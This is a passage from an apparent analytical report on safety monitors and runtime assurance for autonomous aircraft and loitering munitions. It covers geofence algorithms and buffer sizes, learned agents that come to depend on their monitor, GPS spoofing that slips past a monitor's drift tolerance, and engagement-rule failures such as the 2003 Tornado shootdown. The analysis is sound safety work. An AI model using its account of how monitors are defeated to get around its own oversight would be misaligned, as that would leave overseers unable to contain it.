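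Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. The test points were not a random sample of flying conditions, but even if they had been, the failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. The tests do show that the filter works on a full-size jet against a determined human opponent. Earlier work of this type had been limited to simulation or small drones. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

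### Learned pilots on the same aircraft

None of these flights used guardrails to supervise a learned component, although the X-62A can fly under the control of one. In May 2024 an AI agent flew the aircraft in a simulated dogfight against a crewed F-16, with the Secretary of the Air Force in the cockpit. Shield AI was one of several companies involved. According to its *Autonomy for the World*, it had trained its agents in millions of simulated fights a day by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The rules for stopping a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet.

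The X-62A had a monitor for such experiments. In *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explains that engineers shrink the limits of what the aircraft can do to make a "sandbox" for the software. If the aircraft leaves the sandbox, control passes to a human pilot. A loitering munition does not have that option. The Guardrails flights had an automatic fallback but used a human in place of the learned component, so neither set of flights shows an automatic system taking over a fighter from a neural network to keep it safe.

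Early in the dogfight programme, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively when trying to use its gun. Engineers fixed this by adding the pilots' rule of thumb for closing speed to the training. Shield AI also reports that simulation did not exactly match real flight, which matters as much for a monitor's model as for an agent's training.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a much longer record. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It is a switching design like Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified component.

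In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover (Hobbs et al.). Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Pilots would soon stop trusting an override that often interrupted low flying. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The recovery begins "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. In 2019 a test pilot flew an F-35 through West Virginia, as low as pilots would fly on operations, to confirm that the system gave no false warnings.

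Intervening at the last instant leaves little room for errors in the map, the altimeter or the predicted path. The designers accepted this because pilots who fly low nearly always do so on purpose, and earlier interventions would annoy them. A munition has no pilot, so a monitor can intervene early when the weapon approaches the edge of its permitted area, and the main harm from a mistaken intervention is a missed attack. Designers could therefore rank the requirements differently for a weapon, though a commander who loses many attacks to false alarms may ask for looser limits.

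Before the system entered service, AFRL tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units. By the same calculation as for the VISTA tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups. By June 2023 the system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to Castrejon. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16 but gives no newer total.

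These figures are strong evidence that an automatic override can work for years on a combat aircraft, but they count only successes. Judging the system's reliability would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent and the number of times it intervened without cause. The task is also unusually well suited to an automatic override, because terrain does not move, so engineers can store a map of it in advance, and pilots almost never intend to fly into it.

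### A neural network on the taxiway

In the Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration described earlier, the unverified component was a neural network. According to the company's project page, the team built it on Deep Taxi, a Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground.

Three of the monitors Cofer describes estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The designers prefer the first, which uses satellite navigation. If it is unavailable, or its error is larger than the second monitor's, the system uses the second, which finds the painted line in camera images by conventional edge detection. If both are unavailable, the third monitor tracks the aircraft's accelerations from the last good position. A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate. The team automatically generated both the selector and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification.

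A second program predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked, and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Halting is not always safe, because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also shortens the stopping distance, which falls to a quarter at half the speed with the same braking. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble those in the network's training data. If they do, the aircraft can return to normal speed.

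Besides the network trained on morning images, Cofer's team tested one trained only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors again intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team published no counts of runs, failures or unnecessary stops, so these demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it does. The team also chose the defect, whereas a munition's recogniser could fail in ways nobody anticipated.

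### Qantas Flight 72

All these systems assume that the override is right and the component it supervises may be wrong. On 7 October 2008 an override wrongly pushed down the nose of an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. A wing stalls if that angle becomes too large, so the A330's flight control computers can push the nose down to prevent it. They did this twice, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. In the first dive the nose dropped to about 8 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously.

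The designers had expected sensor faults. The computers compared the three units' readings, and if one differed sharply from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as a valid reading. Investigators found no other case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

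The code that caused the dives was conventional, certified software with no learned component, and it had the kind of sensor checking that ASTM requires of an input manager. A flaw that appears once in 28 million hours would almost certainly not have shown up in five test flights or in 1,670 pull-ups. Engineers could have found it by analysing every possible sequence of sensor readings, but only if they had thought to include two spikes arriving 1.2 seconds apart.

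The accident also shows that a fallback with full authority can be dangerous when its data are wrong. Guardrails has the same weakness in principle. If its navigation system placed the geofence on the wrong side of the aircraft, the filter would resist a pilot who was trying to turn away from the real boundary.

The worst that false data can do to a munition depends on the fallback. If the fallback only steers the munition back towards the middle of its box, false data may send the munition outside. If the fallback dives the munition into a place that planners have chosen as empty, false data could turn a harmless flight into a strike on the wrong place. A monitor therefore needs evidence that it intervenes when it should and that it doesn't intervene unnecessarily. Most published tests concentrate on the first.

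### Agents that learn behind a filter

Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks came to depend on the filter that protected them in training. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), including Hobbs at AFRL, examined this problem more widely in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents in simulation to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of runtime assurance and two learning algorithms, and then tested the agents with and without the protection.

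Some but not all agents came to depend on the protection. This was more common with the algorithm that learns only from its latest attempts than with the one that also reuses older experience.

An agent that depends on its monitor makes the monitor a single point of failure, although the safety proof still holds. Suppose a munition's agent would leave its box once in a thousand searches if it flew alone, and its monitor fails once in a thousand searches. If the two failures are independent, the munition leaves the box about once in a million searches. If the agent has learned to rely on the monitor and tries to leave in every search, the rate rises to once in a thousand. Testers may not notice the difference if they only test the agent and monitor together, so they also need to test the agent with the monitor switched off, at least in simulation.

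### Combat drones: what has flown and what is planned

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In June 2026 it ordered production versions of two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The aircraft and the software that flies its missions can come from different companies and connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), an interface standard that the Air Force owns.

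The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) distinguishes "flight autonomy", which the aircraft's maker supplies to perform the basic functions of flying, from "mission autonomy", which another supplier provides to handle tactics. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness".

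Flight tests support the claim that the software is interchangeable. *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched in mid-flight from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own Lattice and completed the same mission points under both. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Hivemind flew several of the drones together on 26 October.

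With A-GRA, as with runtime assurance, engineers certify the part that stays the same and replace the part that changes. But the interface only carries commands from one program to another, so the aircraft is protected only if something on the receiving side checks each command and can refuse it. Airworthiness is also narrower than safety in the ordinary sense, because it concerns whether the aircraft can fly without crashing. An update could make the mission software worse at telling a military aircraft from an airliner without affecting airworthiness.

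Shield AI is developing Multi-Monitor Runtime Assurance, a set of monitors that sit between Hivemind and the aircraft's flight control software. The monitors are meant to comply with ASTM's F3269-21. *Resilient Shield*, a company blog post (Logan, December 2025), describes three sets of flights.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cessna 170, a light aircraft | The ground-collision monitor gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
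| August 2025 | Believer, a remote-control aircraft flown by Hivemind | Hivemind planned a path into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened |
| November 2025 | Bearhawk 5, a light aircraft | The company tested the ground monitor with one that keeps a distance from other traffic, including a case with terrain on one side and traffic on the other |

The monitor was responsible for stopping Hivemind only in the August flights, which used a small model aircraft and simulated hills. Logan does not give the number of runs or say whether the part of Hivemind that planned the path was a neural network. In the November flights, the other aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, which an enemy aircraft would not do.

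According to Logan's account, Shield AI planned to add a system for avoiding non-cooperative aircraft and to offer the monitors to customers by mid-2026. The company also said that the design would suit aircraft of every size, up to the Air Force's combat drones. The formation flight in October 2026 showed that Hivemind can fly those drones, but it did not test whether a monitor would stop Hivemind from flying one into the ground.

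*Compliance by Design I*, a post by the researcher Gerald Mako, claims more than the company's flight record shows. It describes monitors that keep the AI within safe limits "even under degraded conditions or unexpected threats", and says this helps legal review. The three sets of flights dealt with terrain and air traffic, and none involved jamming, damage or an enemy.

### Has anyone tested a monitor on a weapon's release?

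Both American drones have fired missiles. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only as data. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert. The YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay in November, also at a digital target, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

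In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), an Anduril executive says that in July the software received a track of the target, an operator then told the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired. Trevithick also describes two tests in December 2025 in which a Turkish Kizilelma and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired air-to-air missiles at real target drones.

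The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". In the same press release, General Dale White says that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person orders the attack and the aircraft handles the steps that follow. The parameters would then be a kind of envelope, but the Air Force does not explain what they are or what enforces them.

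These shots all tested whether a drone fires when it should. Testing a monitor requires trying to make the drone fire when it should not, much as the VISTA pilots tested the geofence by flying at it. Testers could order an attack on a target just outside the engagement zone, let the operator's approval expire a second before release, or feed the aircraft a false position, then count the releases the monitor wrongly allowed or blocked. No account of these firings describes such a trial, though militaries may have run some in secret. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" of its next exercise with the drones, in December 2026.

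Digital targets would suit much of this work, because testing the checks on position, time and approval does not require a real missile or target. They would be less useful for testing whether a monitor can catch a recogniser's mistakes, which requires real camera images of buses, lorries and armoured vehicles in bad light and half hidden.

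## Can a weapon be held inside a geofence or engagement zone?

A geofence is one of the easiest limits to state exactly, since it needs only a boundary on a map and the weapon's own position. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that pilots who flew the VISTA F-16 at its geofence could not cross it. An engagement zone is harder to enforce because it limits where and when a weapon may attack, and often what it may attack. The monitor then needs facts about the target as well as the weapon. An enemy can also jam or fake the satellite signals the weapon uses to find its position.

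### How a geofence check works

A geofence monitor repeats five steps throughout the flight:

1. Estimate the vehicle's position.
2. Test whether that position is inside the fence.
3. Predict where the vehicle could go next.
4. Compare the prediction with the fence, leaving a buffer for delays and errors.
5. If too little room remains, order a fallback manoeuvre, usually a turn.

The position normally comes from satellite navigation, and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, fills the gaps between satellite fixes. Commercial drones usually run the geofence on the autopilot's own processor and sensors. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that if such an autopilot fails, the geofence fails too.

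The fence is usually a polygon with a lowest and a highest altitude. One way to test whether a point is inside is to draw a line from it in any direction and count the edges the line crosses. An odd number means the point is inside.

NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source package of polygon algorithms, includes a second method, which *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, describes in detail. The program divides the map into quarters centred on the vehicle and records which quarter each corner of the polygon falls in. It then goes round the polygon edge by edge, adding 1 when an edge leads anticlockwise into the next quarter and subtracting 1 when an edge leads clockwise. An edge that leads to the opposite quarter counts double. If the total is zero, the vehicle is outside the polygon.

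From any point inside the loitering munition's square box, the four corners lie in four different quarters, so each edge adds 1 and the total is 4. From a point due east of the box, two corners lie to the north-west and two to the south-west, so one edge adds 1, another subtracts 1, and the total is 0.

Computers round numbers, and rounding can send the program down the wrong branch. Moscato and colleagues found a point almost exactly on an edge that the computer placed inside the fence, although exact arithmetic places it outside. For a box a few kilometres wide, an error of that size is smaller than an atom, so it would not matter in practice. A wrong answer for a point well away from the fence would be more serious. They also showed that rounding can corrupt the count for a single edge even when the vehicle is far from it. Researchers suspect that the errors on different edges then cancel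 out, but nobody has proved it.

The solution was to replace each comparison with a stricter one. The test "is x at least 0?" becomes "is x at least e?", where e is the largest possible rounding error, and a matching test checks whether x is below −e. If neither holds, the program returns a warning instead of an answer. A weapon's monitor could respond to this warning as if the weapon were outside.

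A test of whether the vehicle is inside the boundary can't stop it from leaving. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, call this test insufficient for predictive intervention. The test can also miss a breach if the vehicle cuts across a corner between two position fixes. The aircraft monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) catches such breaches by checking whether the line between the last position and the current one crosses an edge of the boundary, but only after the vehicle has left.

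A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at a geofence, so its monitor has to simulate the turn in advance. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2021) presents a formally verified algorithm that predicts a breach and picks a manoeuvre to prevent it. The algorithm models a turn more realistically than a plain circle does, because sideways acceleration builds up gradually, as it does when an aircraft rolls into a bank. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the algorithm and worked, with US Air Force funding, on a verified watchdog to keep autonomous aircraft inside a test range.

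*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), an article about that work, warns that the fallback and the main controller can interfere with each other, so that the vehicle makes no progress. This could easily happen to a munition. If its recogniser spots an armoured vehicle just outside the geofence, the munition may steer back towards the boundary each time the fallback turns it away, until the search time runs out.

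### How large the buffer must be

Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, give a formula for the distance at which a monitor must act:

d = cΔ + 2σ + c²/(2a)

Here c is the speed towards the fence, Δ the time between position updates, σ the standard deviation of the position error and a the braking deceleration. The last term is the stopping distance of a vehicle that can hover. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the radius of its turn replaces it:

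R = V² / (g tan φ)

V is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of bank. Suppose the munition searches at 50 m/s and its fallback is a level turn at 45 degrees of bank. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so R is 2,500 divided by 9.81, or about 255 m.

The munition covers another 100 m if the system takes two seconds to react, and an allowance of 30 m for navigation error brings the total to 385 m. In *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026) measured a delay of 1.03 seconds in a small drone system, including 1.0 second waiting for the next satellite fix. The two seconds also allow time for the munition to roll into its turn.

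Taking 385 m off every side shrinks the 4 km box to a 3.23 km square, which has 65 percent of the original area. Speed has the largest effect, as it did for the altitude floor. At 70 m/s the buffer grows to about 670 m, leaving 44 percent of the box.

The 30 m allowance for navigation error gives less protection than it appears to. If 30 m is two standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, then about 2 percent of the time the munition will be more than 30 m closer to the fence than it calculates. Reducing that chance to one in a billion requires an allowance of six standard deviations, or 90 m. Satellite positioning errors are often worse than a bell curve predicts, especially where buildings or hills reflect the signals.

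A 10 m/s wind blowing towards the fence carries the munition at least another 80 m during the eight seconds it needs to turn parallel to the fence.

A fixed buffer also fails in the corners. A munition flying straight at one edge stops approaching it after a quarter turn. If it flies diagonally into a corner, it has to turn through 135 degrees before it stops approaching the second edge, and it moves 1.71 turn radii, or 435 m, towards that edge during the turn. With reaction time and navigation error added, it needs 536 m. A monitor that waited until the munition was 385 m from both edges would let it fly about 150 m outside. Simulating the turn from the current heading avoids this but makes the monitor more complicated. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder problem of avoiding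 other aircraft and the fence at the same time, and presents a filter tested in simulation.

Ground vehicles are easier to keep inside a geofence because they can brake. A robot moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 10 m. Yu and Scheidegger's safety filter can brake, steer or do both, based on the distance to the nearest edge of the polygon. They tested it in a driving simulator with electric and combustion cars.

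Their monitor predicts the car's motion with a physical model that a neural network corrects. They report that this works much better than the physical model alone. But the monitor then contains a learned component, so a certifier would still have to verify a network, or else bound its error and enlarge the buffer to match.

### What engineers have verified

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues cite this incident as a reason to build geofences that do not depend on the autopilot. Their system, NASA's Safeguard, is a separate box that can attach to almost any small drone and has its own software and navigation sensors.

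Safeguard draws three boundaries. The drone must never cross the *hard* boundary. The *terminate* boundary lies inside it by a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel if its motors lost power. The *warning* boundary lies further in, at a multiple of ε that the operator chooses. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the pilot or autopilot to turn away. If that fails, it can cut the motors at the terminate boundary, and the drone falls inside the fence. Both inner boundaries move during the flight as the drone's speed and height change.

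The team wrote formal specifications for Safeguard's main functions and proved many of the smaller functions inside them correct. The proofs apply to exact real numbers, not to the rounded numbers a computer uses, so the team also tested the program itself on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Where the program and the specification disagreed, the team confirmed that the point lay very close to an edge.

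Balachandran and colleagues proved that their limit on closing speed keeps a vehicle away from a section of fence, but the proof assumes that update delays and position errors, two of the three terms in the buffer, are negligible. In a simulation, a filter based on the limit kept a drone out of a forbidden area that it had entered several times when noisy commands went unfiltered. The filter did not allow for sensor error either.

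The most thorough chain of proof comes from programmes run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) started with a surveillance drone whose route-planning software was old and vulnerable to attack. They isolated the planner and added a geofence monitor that checks every flight plan and raises an alert if the plan leaves a permitted zone or enters a forbidden one. A tool generated the monitor's code from a formal specification and proved that the machine code preserves the specification's meaning. The system ran on seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core that prevents programs from interacting in ways the design does not allow. Engineers can use this isolation to meet Wan and colleagues' condition that an untrusted component has no other path to the controls.

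The generated code is in a programming language that pauses programs now and then to free memory, which is a drawback in an aircraft. Cofer and colleagues advise caution where timing must be strictly predictable.

| System | What engineers proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Many core functions, for exact numbers | Rounding and the off-the-shelf hardware |
| PolyCARP's inside test | The C code gives the exact answer or a warning | A proof of the method from first principles; Moscato and colleagues rely on its agreement with a second algorithm |
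| Balachandran and colleagues' speed limit | Obeying it keeps the vehicle off the fence | Update delays and position errors |
| DARPA geofence monitor | The machine code matches the specification | Whether the aircraft follows the approved plan |

None of these proofs can establish that the position fed into the software is correct.

NASA has flown Safeguard as part of a larger safety system. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 in which it could command the drone. The drone had eight rotors and flew inside a triangular geofence with sides of about 600 m. In the two flights they analyse in detail, a low battery and computer-generated buildings and crowds triggered the safety system's interventions, and the geofence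 triggered none. The safety system also acted through the drone's commercial autopilot, and Ancel and colleagues note that a full design would have its own assured controller in case the autopilot lost control.

### When satellite navigation fails

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Both are common in the war in Ukraine. In August 2025 an attack drone crashed and exploded in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone heading for a target in Russia and that Russian electronic interference had pushed it off course.

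A jammed munition can continue on its inertial unit, but small errors in measured acceleration and rotation add up, so its position becomes less certain the longer it flies. Suppose the uncertainty grows by 2 m/s. After t seconds without satellites, the buffer is

385 + 2t metres

After five minutes the buffer is 985 m and about a quarter of the box remains permitted. After ten minutes 4 percent does. The centre of the box is 2,000 m from each edge, so no permitted point is left after about 807 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. The munition may still be inside the box, but the monitor can no longer guarantee it.

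| Growth in position error | Time until no permitted point is left |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 54 minutes |
| 1 m/s | 27 minutes |
| 2 m/s | 13 minutes |
| 5 m/s | 5 minutes |

These rates are illustrative, and the error of a real inertial unit often grows faster as time passes. If a weapon lost its satellite signal at the start of a 40-minute search, its position error would have to grow by less than about 0.67 m/s on average. A better inertial unit achieves this but costs more, which matters for a weapon that is destroyed when used.

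Planners could also draw a bigger box. With drift of 2 m/s, a munition would need a box at least 10.4 km wide to search for 40 minutes without satellite navigation. That is nearly seven times the area of the original, and staff would have to check all of it for hospitals, homes and roads before launch.

A third approach is to find the position without satellite signals. Safeguard has a second positioning system, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, for use near tall buildings, where satellite signals are poor. Nobody can set up such a network around a target area in enemy territory. A munition could instead compare camera images with a stored map, which works better by day and over distinctive ground than at night or over open fields.

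NASA's test system was much stricter about position than the munition in this example. Ancel and colleagues set the failure levels for navigation at six satellites and 10 m of horizontal uncertainty, and the system ordered an immediate landing on failure. Because a munition with a live warhead can't land almost anywhere, as a small drone over an empty test range can, its designers have a reason to let it keep flying with a growing buffer.

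Spoofing is more dangerous to the guarantee than jamming, because a monitor that doesn't detect a false position won't enlarge its buffer. The monitor can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject sudden jumps, but it has to tolerate some disagreement because the inertial unit drifts. If it accepts a drift of up to 2 m/s, an enemy who shifts the false position at 1.9 m/s stays within the tolerance and moves the munition 570 m in five minutes. That exceeds the 385 m buffer, so the munition can end up outside the box even though the monitor's verified code works correctly.

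### The vehicle, the warhead and the fragments

A geofence on the vehicle supports the claim that the vehicle stays inside the boundary. The safety of civilians outside it also depends on the warhead landing inside and its blast and fragments staying inside.

An aircraft can stay inside a geofence while a bomb it drops lands outside. A bomb released 1,000 m above the ground from an aircraft flying at 50 m/s takes about 14 seconds to fall and travels roughly 700 m forward, ignoring air resistance. If the aircraft releases it 385 m from the fence while heading outwards, the bomb lands more than 300 m outside, even if the aircraft turns back in time. The monitor therefore has to predict the point of impact and block the release if that point is outside the fence.

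A loitering munition explodes where its dive ends, but its target may move during the dive. A lorry driving at 15 m/s covers 150 m during a ten-second dive and could cross the boundary before the munition reaches it. A monitor that checks the zone only when the dive begins would miss this crossing. The monitor must either include a margin for the target's movement or be able to break off the dive.

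Safeguard predicts that a drone that loses power will follow the path of a thrown object. This is reasonable for a multi-rotor drone, but a winged munition would glide. If it travels 8 m forward for every metre of height it loses, a munition that loses power at 300 m could come down 2.4 km away. Even if it started in the middle of the 4 km box, it would land 400 m outside after gliding straight towards an edge.

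The third claim depends on the warhead. If its fragments can injure people at 200 m, every point of impact has to be at least 200 m inside the boundary, plus an allowance for error. Dill and colleagues similarly say that designers of ordinary drones should consider energetic parts that fly beyond the limit when something breaks. A manufacturer's certificate that "the munition will not leave the box" does not cover fragments, so the certificate should state which of the three claims it covers.

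### Engagement rules on Aegis and Patriot

Navies and armies have used automatic limits on engagement for decades, mainly against missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle one by one. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its weapons. The ship's crew can write rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats an object that meets certain conditions.

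In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes several settings for Aegis. In the more manual ones, a person has to order each launch. In the most automatic, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any object that meets the conditions of an active statement unless somebody stops it. The crew can also turn a key to prevent all launches.

A hypothetical statement might cover any object within 20 km of the ship that is flying towards it faster than 600 m/s, below 100 m, and without a friendly reply to the ship's electronic challenge. All but the last of these conditions define an engagement zone, though one that moves with the ship and limits speed and direction as well as place. The crew controls the time limit by switching the statement on and off.

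The radar measures distance, speed, height and direction, so a simple program can check all of them. The conditions also help to recognize threats, because almost nothing harmless flies at twice the speed of sound just above the waves. They are less useful against slower threats, whose speed and height may match those of an airliner.

Checking measured conditions before launch can also catch human mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the Navy's investigation found that the ship's own data showed it climbing. An automatic block on launches against climbing aircraft would have prevented this launch, though an enemy who knew about the block could exploit it.

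The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system can launch by itself, and the operator's role is to intervene if something is wrong. In both modes, the computer first classifies each object from its flight path, speed and other measurements, so the operator starts from the computer's classification.

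### The Tornado shootdown of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004), the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions) flying straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

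The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were based on the many such missiles in use around the world, and the inquiry found them too broad for a war against Iraq, whose known weapons would have justified tighter ones. It also concluded that if the crew had waited to fire, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

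The Tornado's missing reply made things worse. Friendly aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio challenge, and the inquiry thought the Tornado's device had probably failed without alerting the crew. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken device, or an airliner without the military codes.

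A verified monitor enforcing the same criteria would not have prevented this launch. It would have correctly confirmed that the object's speed, direction and height were within the limits and that no friendly reply had arrived. The error was inferring from those measurements that the object was a missile. Proving that the code matches its specification does not prevent this error when friendly aircraft also meet the specification's criteria for enemy missiles.

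Tighter criteria reduce such errors but let some real missiles through. How tight they should be depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war where some 60 Patriot units were deployed, which gave batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If one observation in a million leads to a false match, five million observations produce about five false matches. The task force also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

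### Which limits need recognition?

A monitor on the loitering munition could enforce some limits using only the munition's instruments. Other limits require measurements of the target, and some require a judgement about what the target is.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Does it depend on recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays in the box and above a minimum height | Its own position and altitude | No |
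| The search ends after 40 minutes | A clock | No |
| The point of impact is in the engagement zone | The munition's position, and the target's distance, direction and movement | No, once the sensors are tracking an object |
| The target is moving faster than a set speed | Several measurements of the target's position | No, but speed gives only a hint of what it is |
| The target has not identified itself as friendly | A radio challenge and any reply | No, but silence is not proof of an enemy |
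| The target is an armoured vehicle | Camera or radar images | Yes |

Safeguard already covers limits of the first kind. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes how it can limit a drone's speed and altitude as well as keep it within its region. The time limit is the hardest for an enemy to attack, provided the monitor keeps its own time. Many systems set their clocks by satellite, so a spoofer could extend the 40-minute limit, but even a cheap quartz clock in the monitor would be off by less than a second over the whole search.

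Limits based on a target's speed and height help Aegis much more than they would help this munition. Tanks and lorries drive at similar speeds on the same roads, and speed can't distinguish a parked tank from a parked bus. Civilian vehicles carry no device that replies to a military identification signal. A monitor could block attacks on anything moving faster than 100 km/h, which would protect some cars on a fast road, but most of the traffic in the box would pass every test that does not involve recognising the type of vehicle.

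## Can a machine enforce a no-strike list?

While a geofence keeps a weapon inside one large area, a no-strike list marks many small places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A monitor can compare an aim point with thousands of entries in a fraction of a second, and engineers can prove that it makes the comparison correctly. The protection then depends on people listing the right places at the right coordinates and loading the list into the weapon.

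### How the US military compiles its lists

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later version, sets out detailed American rules. It makes the commander of each region responsible for approving the no-strike list and recommends a single coordinator to manage it.

The instruction divides protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals (military ones as well as civilian), schools, religious and cultural sites, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, and dams whose destruction could flood civilian areas. Category II covers housing, public utilities, food stores, and meeting places such as stadiums and markets. Each type of facility has a five-digit code in a central intelligence database. The code for a hospital, for example, is 43410. Staff can produce a "rudimentary"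 list by searching the database for protected codes, and then improve it in several steps:

1. *Nomination.* Military units, other government departments and allies report protected sites, with each site's function, coordinates and outline.
2. *Verification.* Analysts check the code and look for errors such as duplicate records and mismatched names. If an unverified site is in danger, the command can list it first and verify it later.
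3. *Distribution.* After approval, the command sends the list to every level of its forces and updates it as sites change.
4. *Use.* Staff must check each target against the latest list before an attack.

A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may then take it off the list, and staff must record the time and the reason. Exceptions cover troops under fire from the site and urgent strikes where intelligence confirms the military use. The database keeps the old protected code beside a new "hostile" one. If the site shows no sign of returning to its former function after 12 months, staff should delete the protected record and keep the site under review, so a school that reopened after that would return to the list only if a reviewer noticed.

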